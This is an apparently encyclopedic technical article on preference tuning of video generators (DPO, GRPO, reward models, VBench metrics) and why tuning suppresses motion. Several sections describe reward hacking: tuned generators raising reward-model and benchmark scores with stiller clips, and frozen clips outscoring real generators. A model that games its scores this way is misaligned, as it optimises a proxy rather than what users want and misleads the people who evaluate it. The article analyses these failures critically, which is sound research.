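# Motion suppression and reward hacking in preference-tuned video generators

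## How video generators are tuned on preferences, and how motion is measured

A text-to-video generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a short clip. Developers first train it on a large collection of videos. Many then use preference tuning, which trains it further so that its clips get higher ratings from people or from a model that imitates their judgments. The methods come from work on chatbots and image generators. Preference tuning makes clips cleaner, but in several experiments it has also reduced their motion.

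Preference tuning can reduce the amount of movement in generated videos even when nobody asks for less. This is called motion suppression. Before tuning, a generator given the prompt "a dancer leaps across a stage" might show a dancer leaping, but with a left arm that bends in the wrong place. After tuning, it might show a dancer with two correct arms and a crisp costume who only shifts her weight slightly. Many people would pick the second clip because it is cleaner. *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar choice, between a nearly static clean clip and a moving clip with distorted limbs or flicker, as typical of what annotators face.

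### From noise to a clip

Video contains so much data that most generators do not work directly on pixels. An encoder compresses the clip in space and time into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder turns a finished latent back into frames. The generator itself works on the latent. Choi, Lee and colleagues explain in *Improving Motion in Image-to-Video Models via Adaptive Low-Pass Guidance* (2025) that it usually denoises the whole sequence at once rather than frame by frame.

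To train it, developers take the latent of a real video, $x_0$, and an array of pure random noise of the same size, $x_1$, and mix them: $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, with $t$ anywhere between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and the prompt, and has to guess the direction that leads from the video to the noise, $v = x_1 - x_0$. The flow-matching loss is the squared error of that guess:

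$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert v - v_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2$$

To make a new clip, the sampler starts from pure noise at $t=1$, computes the network's direction, takes a small step backwards along it, and repeats until $t=0$. This notation follows *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025); Choi and colleagues reverse the time scale. A diffusion model in the older sense predicts the noise in the mixture instead of the direction, and samples in much the same way.

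Early steps, when the array is still mostly noise, control the global movement, as Wu and colleagues note. They largely determine whether the dancer leaps. Later steps fill in local detail, such as her face.

The flow-matching loss does not rank one training video above another, so the network learns to imitate the whole collection, including dull and shaky footage. Any preference for better videos has to be added after this training.

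### Three routes for preferences

The usual starting point is one objective:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x_0, y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0 \mid y)\,\Vert\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0 \mid y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the prompt and $r$ is the reward, a number estimating how much people would like the clip. $p_\theta$ is the distribution of clips from the model being trained, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the distribution from a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL term measures how far apart the two distributions are, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Without this penalty, the best strategy would be to always produce the highest-scoring clip for each prompt. Some implementations drop the penalty and rely on short training or small updates to keep the model close to its starting point.

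Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for this objective without a reward model in the training loop. It learns from preference pairs: two clips for one prompt, with a label saying which is better. Liu and colleagues adapted the method to flow models. Write $w$ for the winning clip and $l$ for the losing one, and define

$$a = \lVert v^w - v_\theta(x_t^w,t)\rVert^2 - \lVert v^w - v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t^w,t)\rVert^2$$

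$$b = \lVert v^l - v_\theta(x_t^l,t)\rVert^2 - \lVert v^l - v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t^l,t)\rVert^2$$

The Flow-DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FD}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\tfrac{\beta}{2}(a-b)\right)\right]$$

The term $a$ compares the model in training with the frozen reference on the winning clip, and is negative when the model denoises that clip better than the reference does. The term $b$ is the same comparison on the losing clip. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so $a$ and $b$ are both zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The model can then lower the loss either by getting better at denoising the winner or by getting worse at denoising the loser. A large $\beta$ makes the loss level off after a small change, which keeps the model close to the reference.

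In the dancers example, the still clip is $w$ and the leaping clip with the bad arm is $l$. The label records which clip won but not why, so the update moves the model toward whatever distinguishes the still clip and away from whatever distinguishes the other, including the leap.

Translating DPO literally from diffusion models to flow models gives a weight that depends on the noise level, $\beta(1-t)^2$. This weight vanishes at the noisy end, so the model is freest to drift in the steps that determine the broad movement. Liu and colleagues got bad results with this version, described below, and settled on a constant $\beta$.

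Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is reinforcement learning. The generator makes a group of $G$ clips for one prompt, a reward model scores each of them, and the training code converts the scores into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update then makes the denoising steps behind clips with a positive advantage more likely, and those behind clips with a negative advantage less likely. (A flow sampler gives the same clip every time from the same starting noise, so implementations add a little fresh noise at each step to create probabilities that the update can adjust.) Suppose four dancer clips score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Their advantages are about 1.6, 0, −0.5 and −1.1, and if the top clip is the still one, the update favors stillness. Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation, scores of 0.69, 0.66, 0.65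 and 0.64 would give the same four advantages. A reward model that scores still clips only slightly higher can therefore push the generator toward stillness as strongly as one that scores them much higher, if little else in the group varies.

Reward backpropagation is the most direct way to tune a generator on preferences. If the reward model is differentiable, training code can score a clip and propagate the gradient of that score back through the decoder and the sampling steps to update the generator's weights. This is computationally demanding for video. Liu and colleagues, who used reward gradients to steer sampling rather than to train, found the pass through the decoder demanding enough that they built a separate small reward model to score latents. Backpropagation also gives the generator far more specific feedback than GRPO, which provides one number per clip. The gradient gives a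 direction for every pixel, and some of those directions raise the score without changing anything a viewer would value.

GRPO and reward backpropagation generate new clips throughout training, so the generator can start producing kinds of clips on which nobody has compared the reward model with human judgments. Plain DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs, but the labels on those pairs may still come from a reward model. For their training runs, Liu and colleagues replaced the human labels on their pairs with labels from their own reward model, so that the same model could judge the results consistently afterwards.

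### Reward models and reward hacking

A reward model gives a clip a score meant to predict human judgment. Most video reward models now start from a vision-language model, a network that takes images or video together with text. The standard way to learn scores from preference pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer clip $w$ to clip $l$ at $\sigma(r(w) - r(l))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Training fits the scores to make the collected labels as probable as possible.

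The reward model of Liu and colleagues is VideoReward; Wu and colleagues, among others, call it VideoAlign. Its training data cover 16,000 prompts, 108,000 clips from twelve generators and 182,000 labeled pairs. For each pair, annotators chose a winner or declared a tie, separately on three questions, and the model has three matching outputs, or heads:

- Visual quality covers what a single frame can show, such as clarity, detail, plausibility and beauty.
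- Motion quality covers what happens over time.
- Text alignment covers the fit between the clip and the prompt, including the actions and camera movements that the prompt describes.

The network processes the video first and produces the visual and motion scores before it processes the prompt, so only the text-alignment score can draw on both. Liu and colleagues chose this order because otherwise the same video could get different visual scores under different prompts. As a result, the motion score cannot reflect what movement the user asked for. The nearly still dancer gets the same motion score as it would if the prompt had asked for a statue. The model also receives only two frames per second, so it misses most flicker between neighboring frames.

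A score of this kind is an error-prone proxy for human judgment. On the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built from recent generators, VideoReward agrees with the human label on 73.6 percent of the pairs with a clear overall winner, and on 74.7 percent for motion quality, where guessing would give 50. That was the best result among the models they compared. A reward model can also become less accurate as generators change. VideoScore, an earlier model that learned mainly from clips by older generators, gets 71.7 percent right on a benchmark of mostly older clips but 50.2 percent on the newer ones, about the same as guessing. Tuning can cause the same problem because it changes the generator, and *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025) proposes collecting fresh human labels at intervals for that reason.

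Reward hacking means raising a score without improving, or while worsening, what the score was meant to measure. The failed version of Flow-DPO, whose weight vanishes at high noise, is an example. Liu and colleagues report that, on one set of test prompts, VideoReward gave the tuned model a higher motion-quality score than the starting model 91 percent of the time. But the tuned model won on text alignment only 28 percent of the time, and its quality score on VBench, an independent benchmark, fell from 84.4 to 81.5. With constant $\beta$, the motion win rate was lower, at 81 percent, but the text-alignment win rate rose to 68 percent and the VBench quality score barely changed. VideoReward also labeled the training pairs, so a high win rate is weak evidence on its own. Human raters checked only the constant-$\beta$ version.

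Liu and colleagues warn that VideoReward can keep giving high scores while people see a marked fall in quality, and they attribute this to the reward being differentiable. That explanation fits reward backpropagation, but it cannot fully explain the problem in DPO, which does not use the reward model's gradient and still produced the case above.

Motion suppression and reward hacking overlap, but they are not the same. If people prefer a video of a dancer standing still to one of a dancer leaping with a distorted arm, a reward model that scores the still video higher is accurate. The problem is then in the comparison, which didn't include a leap without the distortion.

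### What VBench measures

Much of the evidence on motion uses metrics from the benchmark *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023). Nine of its sixteen dimensions measure how well a video fits its prompt, and the other seven measure video quality regardless of the prompt. *VBench++* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) kept these definitions and added measures for clips that start from a given image.

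Subject consistency measures whether the dancer in the last second is still the same dancer. An image network called DINO turns each frame into a list of features $d_t$ of unit length, and the score averages the similarity of every frame to the first frame and to the frame before it:

$$S_{\text{subject}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{\cos(d_t, d_1) + \cos(d_t, d_{t-1})}{2}$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two feature lists, which is 1 when they are identical.

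Background consistency uses the same formula with features from CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. A video of identical frames gets the maximum score of 1 on both metrics.

Temporal flickering looks at pixels. It takes the mean absolute difference (MAE) between neighboring frames $f^t$ and $f^{t+1}$, averages over all frames and clips, and turns the scale round so that higher is better:

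$$S_{\text{flicker}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathrm{MAE}(f_i^t, f_i^{t+1}), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{255 - S_{\text{flicker}}}{255}$$

Real movement changes pixels too, so Huang and colleagues compute this score only on prompts that ask for static scenes and discard any clip in which they detect motion. They defend the restriction with a human study in which the ranking of generators by flicker hardly depended on how much the clips moved, with correlations of around 99 percent, though the study covered only four generators. Averaging over all pixels can also hide a visible fault. *VideoGen-Eval* (2025) shows a clip with noticeable flicker and a score of 0.9931. That score corresponds to an average change of less than two points per frame on the 255-point scale of pixel values, which a small patch of strong flicker on a steady background could easily produce.

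Motion smoothness measures whether movement is predictable over very short spans. It drops every second frame, fills the gaps with a frame-interpolation model, and compares the filled-in frames with the originals, using the same mean absolute difference and 0-to-1 scale. The model fills each gap as if objects moved along simple paths between neighboring frames, so its frames differ more from the originals when the movement stutters or jumps. A clip without movement scores well because its dropped frames look the same as their neighbors.

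The two remaining measures of appearance score each frame separately, so shuffling the frames of the dancer clip would leave both scores unchanged. For aesthetic quality, a predictor trained on human ratings of images scores each frame from 0 to 10. For imaging quality, an image-quality network called MUSIQ scores each frame for blur, noise and over-exposure. VBench rescales both scores to between 0 and 1 and averages each over all frames.

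Dynamic degree exists because of the gap that these six leave open. Some generators, Huang and colleagues observed, produced static clips even for prompts that described movement, and gained an unfair advantage on the other temporal measures by doing so. The measure relies on optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel moves from one frame to the next, which VBench takes from a network called RAFT. For each clip $i$ it averages the largest 5 percent of the flow values, so that a small moving object still registers, and calls the clip dynamic if this average $m_i$ passes a threshold $\tau$. The score is the share of dynamic clips:

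$$\text{dynamic degree} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\,m_i > \tau\,]$$

This measure is coarse because it records only whether movement passes a threshold. A leap and a walk count the same if both pass, so tuning can remove a good deal of movement before the score changes. The measure also counts camera movement as well as the subject's movement.

A fall in dynamic degree can also have causes other than preference tuning. Choi and colleagues compared the text-to-video and image-to-video versions of Wan 2.1, an open generator, giving the image version the first frames of the text version's clips. Dynamic degree fell from 39.4 percent in the text version to 32.1 percent in the image version without any preference tuning, while smoothness and flicker scores changed by 0.3 points. Showing motion suppression in the sense used here requires comparing the same model before and after tuning,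 on the same kind of input.

The penalty for a still clip in the final ranking depends on the weights. Huang and colleagues argued against reducing video quality to one number, and their results table lists the sixteen dimensions separately, but the benchmark's public leaderboard also gives a total. It rescales each dimension between an approximate minimum and maximum, gives dynamic degree a weight of 0.5 and the other six quality measures a weight of 1 each, and then counts the quality score four times as heavily as the score for fit to the prompt. Dynamic degree thus makes up about 6 percent of the total, while the two consistency scores, flickering and smoothness together make up about 49 percent. Because the rescaling also stretches the narrow ranges of those four, a model can offset a 20-point loss in dynamic degree by gaining roughly 1.2 points on each of them.

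### Three meanings of "good motion"

Papers on this subject use "motion quality" and similar phrases for at least three properties: how much moves, how smoothly it moves, and whether the movement matches the prompt. A clip can score high on one and low on another, as four possible clips for the leaping dancer show.

| Clip | Amount of motion | Smoothness | Fit to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dancer sways gently on the spot | low | high | poor |
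| The camera circles a frozen dancer | high | high | poor |
| The dancer leaps, with stutters | high | low | good |
| The dancer leaps cleanly | high | high | good |

Dynamic degree measures only the amount of motion, and would probably pass every clip here except the swaying one. VBench's motion smoothness would fault only the stuttering leap. To test whether the motion matches the prompt, VBench has a separate human-action dimension, in which a classifier checks whether the action named in the prompt appears in the clip, while VideoReward relies on its text-alignment head. More motion does not always match the prompt better, since a clip of a statue in an empty square should be still.

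VideoReward's motion-quality head combines several properties of motion in one score. Liu and colleagues' guidelines gave annotators six criteria for motion quality: stability between frames, agreement with physical laws, harmonious movement that is not stiff, clean edges during movement, motion that is easy to identify, and clear movement that avoids still scenes. The last criterion concerns the presence of movement itself. A nearly frozen clip meets the criteria for stability and clean edges almost automatically, and has few chances to break a physical law. Annotators had to weigh all six criteria and give one verdict, so a higher motion-quality score after tuning could accompany either more movement or less. *VMBench* (2025), a motion benchmark, measures such properties with five separate scores, including one for smoothness.

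## Benchmark correlations between motion and quality scores

Several common quality scores fall as the motion in a clip increases. For some, this follows from the formula alone. For others, researchers have measured the pattern across thousands of generated clips, and their estimates of its strength vary.

### Why nothing beats a frozen clip on consistency

A frozen clip gets the maximum score of 1 from both VBench's consistency and flicker formulas, because identical frames have a cosine similarity of 1 and a pixel difference of 0. A moving clip can match that consistency score only if its movement leaves the features unchanged. A generator tuned on either score alone could maximize it by repeating one frame.

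The formula also gives the price of movement. Suppose the dancer turns steadily, and each new frame rotates the unit-length feature vector by the same angle $\theta$ within one plane. Its similarity to the frame before is always $\cos\theta$, and the similarity of frame $t$ to the first frame is $\cos((t-1)\theta)$. Subject consistency becomes

$$S = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{\cos((t-1)\theta) + \cos\theta}{2}$$

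For a clip of 17 frames this gives:

| Turn per frame | Subject consistency |
|---|---|
| 0° (frozen) | 1.000 |
| 1° | 0.993 |
| 2° | 0.972 |
| 4° | 0.892 |

Doubling the speed roughly quadruples the drop in score. Nearly all of the drop comes from the comparison with the first frame. When the features turn 2° per frame, neighboring frames still have a similarity of 0.9994, but the average similarity to the first frame is 0.944. If the features instead swing 2° out and 2° back repeatedly, they change just as much from frame to frame, but the clip scores 0.9995. Swaying on the spot therefore barely lowers a dancer's score, while a leap that ends in a different pose lowers it much more.

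Motion lowers the consistency score even when a clip has no flaws, so perfect footage of a real dancer would lose as many points as a generated clip with the same motion. *WorldAlign* (2026), which trains generators to keep scenes consistent, therefore interprets DINO feature similarity together with dynamic degree.

### DEVIL's correlations

Whether generated clips follow the same pattern in practice is an empirical question. Liao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models*, studied it with a benchmark called DEVIL. They collected about 800 prompts, spread evenly over five grades of motion from static to very high, and computed seven motion scores for each clip at three time scales:

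- Between neighboring frames, they measured the average optical flow, the change in image structure, and the difference between compact fingerprints of the frames.
- Between longer segments, they measured how little the clip repeats itself, once for small patches of the image and once for whole segments.
- Over the whole clip, they used a video encoder to estimate how much information the later frames add to the first, and they computed the variance of the frames' DINO features.

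Six people graded the motion in clips from six generators. Liao and colleagues fitted a linear regression to three quarters of the clips at each of three time scales, then averaged the results into one dynamics score. On the remaining quarter, the fitted scores correlated with the human grades at 0.96 to 0.98.

They then correlated the dynamics score with existing quality measures, separately for each generator. Every correlation was negative.

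| Quality measure | Range over six generators | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | −0.87 to −0.91 | −0.89 |
| Background consistency | −0.73 to −0.86 | −0.79 |
| Motion smoothness | −0.54 to −0.75 | −0.63 |
| Naturalness | −0.36 to −0.50 | −0.43 |
| Aesthetic score | −0.15 to −0.40 | −0.26 |
| Technical score | −0.09 to −0.31 | −0.21 |

The paper's appendix lists the average for subject consistency as −0.81, but the six values above it average −0.89. Naturalness is a five-level realism rating from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model. Liao and colleagues explain the weaker correlations for the aesthetic and technical scores by noting that these scores are computed on each frame independently.

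The correlation near −0.9 between DEVIL's dynamics score and VBench's subject consistency is the most striking in the table but the least informative, because it is partly built in. One of DEVIL's seven components, the variance of DINO features, is almost the same quantity as subject consistency with the sign reversed. For features of unit length, the variance equals 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of frames. In the turning example, the variance is 0.007, 0.029 and 0.112 at 1°, 2° and 4° per frame, and subject consistency falls by 0.007, 0.028 and 0.108. The weaker correlations with smoothness and naturalness are better evidence, since those measures do not overlap with the dynamics score in this way.

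Each correlation also compares clips generated from different prompts. DEVIL's prompts range from a portrait of three business people to a volcanic eruption engulfing an island, and an eruption is harder to generate well for reasons besides its speed. A correlation across prompts therefore does not directly show which of two clips from the same dancer prompt people would prefer.

Liao and colleagues also found that highly ranked generators clustered at low motion. They measured each generator's range as the distance between the 1st and 99th percentiles of its dynamics scores. On a scale of 0 to 100, GEN-2, Pika and VideoCrafter2 had ranges of 31, 43 and 34, while StreamingT2V and FreeNoise-LaVie reached 66 and 67. To stop generators from raising their quality scores with slow clips, Liao and colleagues sorted the clips into twelve equal bands of motion, averaged the quality within each band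 and then averaged the bands. GEN-2 scored 93.4 in the lowest third of the motion range and 0 in the highest third, where it apparently made no clips.

The data do not establish that anyone traded motion for score, although the paper says that models "cheat" in this way. GEN-2 scored highest (82.5) on a test of whether livelier prompts produce livelier clips, so its motion did increase with the prompts, but over a narrower range. Most videos in WebVid-2M, a widely used training set, have a dynamics score of 0.4 or less, and a generator could learn to produce little motion from such data without any preference tuning.

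### The same measures on current generators

*Dynamic-I2V* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) later adapted DEVIL's measures to image-to-video generation in a benchmark called DIVE. *MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) computes the seven components within each shot of a multi-shot clip, so that a cut does not count as motion.

Huang, Liang and colleagues also checked the result against human ratings. They had five annotators rate the amount of motion in 218 clips from 14 current systems on a scale of 1 to 5, then compared three automatic measures with those ratings, once clip by clip and once after averaging over each system's clips. The table gives the rank correlations.

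| Motion measure | Clip by clip | System averages |
|---|---|---|
| DEVIL with its original weights | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| DEVIL's components with new weights | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Plain optical flow | 0.63 | 0.47 |

In 2024 the score matched its own raters almost perfectly, but its ranking of current systems barely resembles the human annotators' ranking. Huang, Liang and colleagues point out that its weights came from single-shot clips, and newer generators may be another reason for the mismatch. They fitted their own weights by regression on the same annotators' ratings, then tested them on unseen scripts but not on unseen systems, so the 0.69 may be somewhat too high. On individual clips, plain optical flow does slightly better than either version of the score, without any fitting.

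The MSBench results also don't show the negative correlations between motion and quality that DEVIL found. Ranking the 14 systems by their published averages gives a correlation of about +0.48 between motion and physical plausibility, and +0.14 between motion and the aesthetic score. With so few systems, neither is clearly different from zero. The plausibility score is also tied to motion because the judge counts a subject that should move but stays frozen as a failure.

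Both findings can be right, because DEVIL's correlations compare clips from one generator and these correlations compare different systems. Each system may lose quality when it generates more motion, while the better systems generate more motion at the same quality.

### Human ratings against a reward model's scores

Two studies that scored separate aspects of a clip disagree in a similar way. In *McSc*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language reward model to judge videos one dimension at a time, using 121,100 annotated videos from five public datasets. The model's scores for motion and visual quality had a strong negative correlation, and they reweighted the DPO loss to counteract it. In *VideoScore*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 people rate 33,600 clips from eleven generators on five aspects. Visual quality and temporal consistency correlated at 0.6, but dynamic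 degree hardly correlated with any other aspect.

The rating scale probably explains part of the difference. Raters in He et al. graded clips as bad, average or good, and reviewers later raised the best clips to a fourth grade, perfect. Under the raters' guidelines, an almost static clip with no errors was to be graded good on temporal consistency. A moving clip with no errors would get the same grade, whereas a continuous similarity score would rank the almost static clip higher.

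The guidelines for dynamic degree required little more than that a clip be obviously not static, so a walk and a leap could easily get the same grade. Raters also had to ignore visual quality when they judged motion, which discourages their impression of one from affecting their grade for the other. Unlike the grades for other aspects, the motion grades were unevenly distributed, and when many clips share a grade, there is little variation to correlate with other scores.

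The choice of generators may matter as much. He and colleagues chose generators ranging from low to high quality, from research models with 256-pixel frames to OpenAI's Sora. A strong generator can produce both more motion and higher quality than a weak one, and such differences could hide a trade-off between motion and quality within each generator. Yang and colleagues build the pairs for each tuning run from clips made by the generator being tuned, so differences between generators cannot hide the trade-off.

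In the VideoScore study's test set of 760 clips, 80 of them real videos, the similarity of DINO features between neighboring frames had a rank correlation of −0.38 with people's motion ratings, and the similarity of CLIP features had one of −0.34. People's quality ratings in the same collection barely depended on motion. The negative relation between consistency scores and motion therefore comes at least partly from the automatic scorer.

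That comparison does not cover Yang and colleagues' reward model, which learned from human labels. The model may have learned the relation between motion and quality scores from those labels, or exaggerated it, for instance by learning that sharp frames and still frames tend to go together. Finding out would require people and the reward model to score the same clips on the same scale.

### How a total can rise while motion falls

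Yang and colleagues also report that VideoCrafter2's total VBench score rose and its motion decreased after tuning with VideoDPO, a DPO method that ranks clips by automatic scores.

| VBench score | Before tuning | After VideoDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic degree | 42.50 | 32.64 |
| Motion smoothness | 97.73 | 92.18 |
| Subject consistency | 96.85 | 95.69 |
| Quality score | 82.20 | 83.07 |
| Fit to the prompt | 73.43 | 77.38 |
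| Total | 80.44 | 81.93 |

VBench's weights reproduce the new total: $0.8 \times 83.07 + 0.2 \times 77.38 = 81.93$. Dynamic degree has a weight of 0.5 out of 6.5, so its fall of 9.86 points lowers the quality score by about 0.76 points and the total by about 0.61. The better fit to the prompt adds $0.2 \times 3.95 = 0.79$ points to the total, which more than offsets the loss from reduced motion.

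The quality score rose as well, although smoothness and subject consistency both fell. The gain must have come from the other four quality measures: background consistency, flickering, aesthetic quality and imaging quality. A generator can therefore raise its total without trading motion for consistency, because gains on other measures can outweigh losses in smoothness and subject consistency.

Because dynamic degree uses a threshold, even someone who reads the separate scores can miss a loss of motion. If tuning slows every clip in the turning example from 4° to 2° per frame and all of them still pass, subject consistency rises from 0.892 to 0.972. The total also rises, and no reported score falls.

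Choi and colleagues describe a further threshold in the calculation, which labels each interval between frames as dynamic or static and counts the clip as dynamic if enough intervals are dynamic. A clip of a dancer who stops partway through can therefore count as much as a clip of one who keeps going.

Liu, Ren and colleagues tested clips with no motion by copying each input image from VBench's image-to-video test into 49 identical frames. They computed the total score without the camera-motion measure. The still clips scored 88.88, higher than the four generators in the comparison, which scored between 88.06 and 88.85. The still clips had the lowest quality score of the five, but it was only 0.6 points below the best.

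The still clips came out ahead because they were more similar to the input image, scoring 99.35 against 96.79 to 98.72 for the generators. Each of the four generators' totals is the plain average of its two scores. By that rule, the still clips' total should be 89.05, which would also put them first. On DIVE's measure of dynamic range, the same still clips scored 0.89 and the generators between 27 and 46.

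One response is to report motion separately from the quality average. *Rebalancing Reference Frame Dominance to Improve Motion in Image-to-Video Models* (2026) does this, and leaves both consistency scores out of the average along with dynamic degree. That removes the largest advantage of still clips, though any smoothness or flicker measure left in the average would continue to favor them.

### When a lower score is correct

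Consistency scores are calculated in a way that necessarily penalizes movement, even when it is flawless. We can't conclude the same about scores for naturalness or visual quality, because fast movement is harder to generate and may actually look worse. Liao and colleagues mention a cat that grows an extra leg and water that flows uphill as typical faults of clips with more motion. A correlation of −0.43 between motion and naturalness could therefore arise because the judge is biased against motion or because clips with more motion have more flaws. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to change the motion without adding flaws, for example by freezing or slowing an existing clip and scoring it again.

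Motion can also increase with little change in other scores. *Beyond Trial-and-Error* (2026) selected image-to-video clips from 100 runs using a measure that checks whether the requested action happens. Dynamic degree rose from 23.0 to 44.9 percent, while five other VBench measures changed little. Selection by a purely perceptual quality score left dynamic degree at 25.5 percent. The paper suggests that the five measures are not sensitive enough to detect subtle improvements. Another possible reason is that many of the additional dynamic clips only just passed the threshold.

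A correlation near zero does not rule out a bias against motion. The comparisons that matter for tuning are between clips for the same prompt, and a scorer could rate the stiller clip higher in most of them. It could still show no correlation over a mixed collection if the generators that produce more motion also produce better clips.

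## What human annotators prefer when they compare videos

People who compare two clips made from the same prompt tend to choose the one with fewer visible flaws. Generators make more mistakes when more things move, so the chosen clip often has less motion. Wu and colleagues argue that this is why preference tuning reduces motion. Annotators may well prefer more motion when it comes without the flaws, but there is less evidence for this.

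### Labels from independent pairs

Researchers usually make a preference pair by running the generator twice on the same prompt, each time from fresh random noise. The two clips can then differ in everything at once, including layout and movement. Wu and colleagues report that many pairs resemble the two dancers described earlier. They compare the resulting preference for calm clips to verbosity bias in chatbot training, where annotators favor longer answers.

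For their own labels, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to select videos whose captions describe demanding movement. They gave it a figure skater's leap and a martial artist's spinning kick as examples, and told it to exclude slow-motion footage. They used 30,000 captions from the roughly 55,000 selected videos as prompts and generated two five-second clips for each. Two labelers judged every pair, choosing the better clip or a tie, and a reviewer corrected mistakes. About 10,000 pairs had a winner, and the other two thirds were discarded as ties.

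Labelers had to weigh text alignment, visual quality and temporal consistency. The amount of motion was not a separate criterion, but it could still count under text alignment, since a skater who never leaves the ice does not match a prompt about a leap. The other two criteria, however, favor still clips.

Dropping the ties may have strengthened the effect, because annotators agree most readily when one clip has an obvious fault. In *TasteRoute*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked nine annotators, five of them professional video creators, to rank clips from 30 generators. They then looked at 19,338 cases in which two annotators had each picked a winner from the same pair.

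| Condition of the two clips | How often two annotators chose the same clip |
|---|---|
| At least one annotator rejected a clip as unacceptable | 83–85% |
| Both acceptable, one with a defect | 64–66% |
| Both clean, text-to-video | 57% |
| Both clean, image-to-video | 62% |

Chance agreement would be 50 percent. If Wu and colleagues' labelers behaved similarly, they were more likely to rate two clean clips as tied, so a larger share of the 10,000 remaining pairs had one flawed clip and one clean one.

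### What ordinary DPO learned from the labels

Wu and colleagues trained their generator on these pairs with the Flow-DPO loss and tested it on two sets of prompts that call for movement. MotionBench, which they assembled, has 419 prompts about human action, and VideoJAM-bench has 128 prompts about action and physical events. The last three rows of the table come from VisionReward, a reward model that scores different aspects of a clip separately.

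| Measure | MotionBench before | MotionBench after | VideoJAM-bench before | VideoJAM-bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic degree | 83.69 | 72.55 | 84.16 | 80.25 |
| Motion smoothness | 93.56 | 97.43 | 92.40 | 93.43 |
| Subject consistency | 88.23 | 91.45 | 88.29 | 91.21 |
| Imaging quality | 56.26 | 61.20 | 55.85 | 60.38 |
| Text alignment | 0.261 | 0.355 | 0.770 | 0.867 |
| Visual quality | 0.112 | 0.172 | 0.192 | 0.371 |
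| Dynamics | 0.840 | 0.709 | 0.680 | 0.535 |

Every measure that Wu and colleagues reported rose on both benchmarks, except the two that track the amount of motion. Supervised fine-tuning on the 55,000 selected videos left dynamic degree almost unchanged, at 84.93 on MotionBench and 83.25 on VideoJAM-bench, so further training on good videos does not explain the loss of motion.

The 3.9-point fall on VideoJAM-bench is not much larger than sampling error, given 128 prompts with five clips each. But VisionReward's dynamics score, which does not depend on a single threshold, fell by about a fifth on the same benchmark.

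These results are indirect evidence about what labelers prefer. Something in the labels or the training pushed the generator toward stillness, but the results don't show how often labelers chose the clip with less motion. Measuring optical flow in both clips of each pair and comparing it with the labelers' choices would test this directly. The choice of pairs does appear to matter, because the same labeling procedure reduced the generator's motion less when both clips in a pair had similar motion. A later section covers this remedy.

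### How the question affects the answer

Two other papers, like Wu and colleagues, left the amount of motion out of their criteria. *Dual-IPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected preferences on fit to the prompt, faithful content and smooth motion. *PhyMotion* (2026), which tunes generators to produce physically plausible human movement, asked people to compare body structure, balance and the naturalness of motion. A dancer who sways gently on the spot could win on all three of *PhyMotion*'s criteria against one who leaps and lands badly.

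Other protocols assess motion on its own, as Liu and colleagues did in their criteria for motion quality. Allen, Doersch and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos*, asked raters about the speed of objects and camera separately from consistency, realism and interactions. Raters can then give a slow clip full marks for consistency and still record that it is slow.

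*Boximator* (2024), a method for steering movement with boxes drawn on the frames, had four raters compare clips. They were told to check first for distortion, blur and inconsistency and, if both clips were free of these, to favor the one with richer content, such as interesting motion rather than a mostly stationary scene. Under this rule, a still dancer beats a moving dancer with a distorted arm, but a dancer who leaps without distortion beats both. Raters following the rule would still tend to choose still clips if most of the moving ones had flaws.

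### VisionReward's weights

A regression can help separate motion from the flaws that accompany it. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, trained a vision-language model to answer 64 yes-or-no questions about a clip. The total score adds up a weight for each yes:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{64} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[A_i = \text{yes}]$$

They used the Bradley–Terry model to fit the weights to 1,795 video pairs judged by humans. Each weight estimates how much a yes answer affects human preference when all other answers are the same. They also published the plain correlation between each answer and human preference.

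| Question | Correlation with preference | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object's motion highly dynamic? | −0.079 | 0 |
| Is it dynamic? | −0.024 | 0 |
| Is it more than minimal? | −0.009 | 0 |
| Is it not static? | −0.014 | 0 |
| Is the camera motion highly dynamic? | −0.054 | 0.112 |
| Is the camera motion more than minimal? | −0.061 | 0.052 |
| Is the object's movement very smooth? | 0.263 | 0.026 |
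| Is it completely realistic? | 0.338 | 0.439 |

Wu and colleagues cite VisionReward's results as evidence that people prefer less object motion and more smoothness. The correlations have the signs this would predict, but the negative ones are very small. With 1,795 pairs, sampling error would be around 0.02, so only the first of the four object-motion questions has a correlation clearly below zero. But VisionReward answers those four questions correctly only 67 to 78 percent of the time, and such errors pull correlations toward zero, so the true relation could be somewhat stronger.

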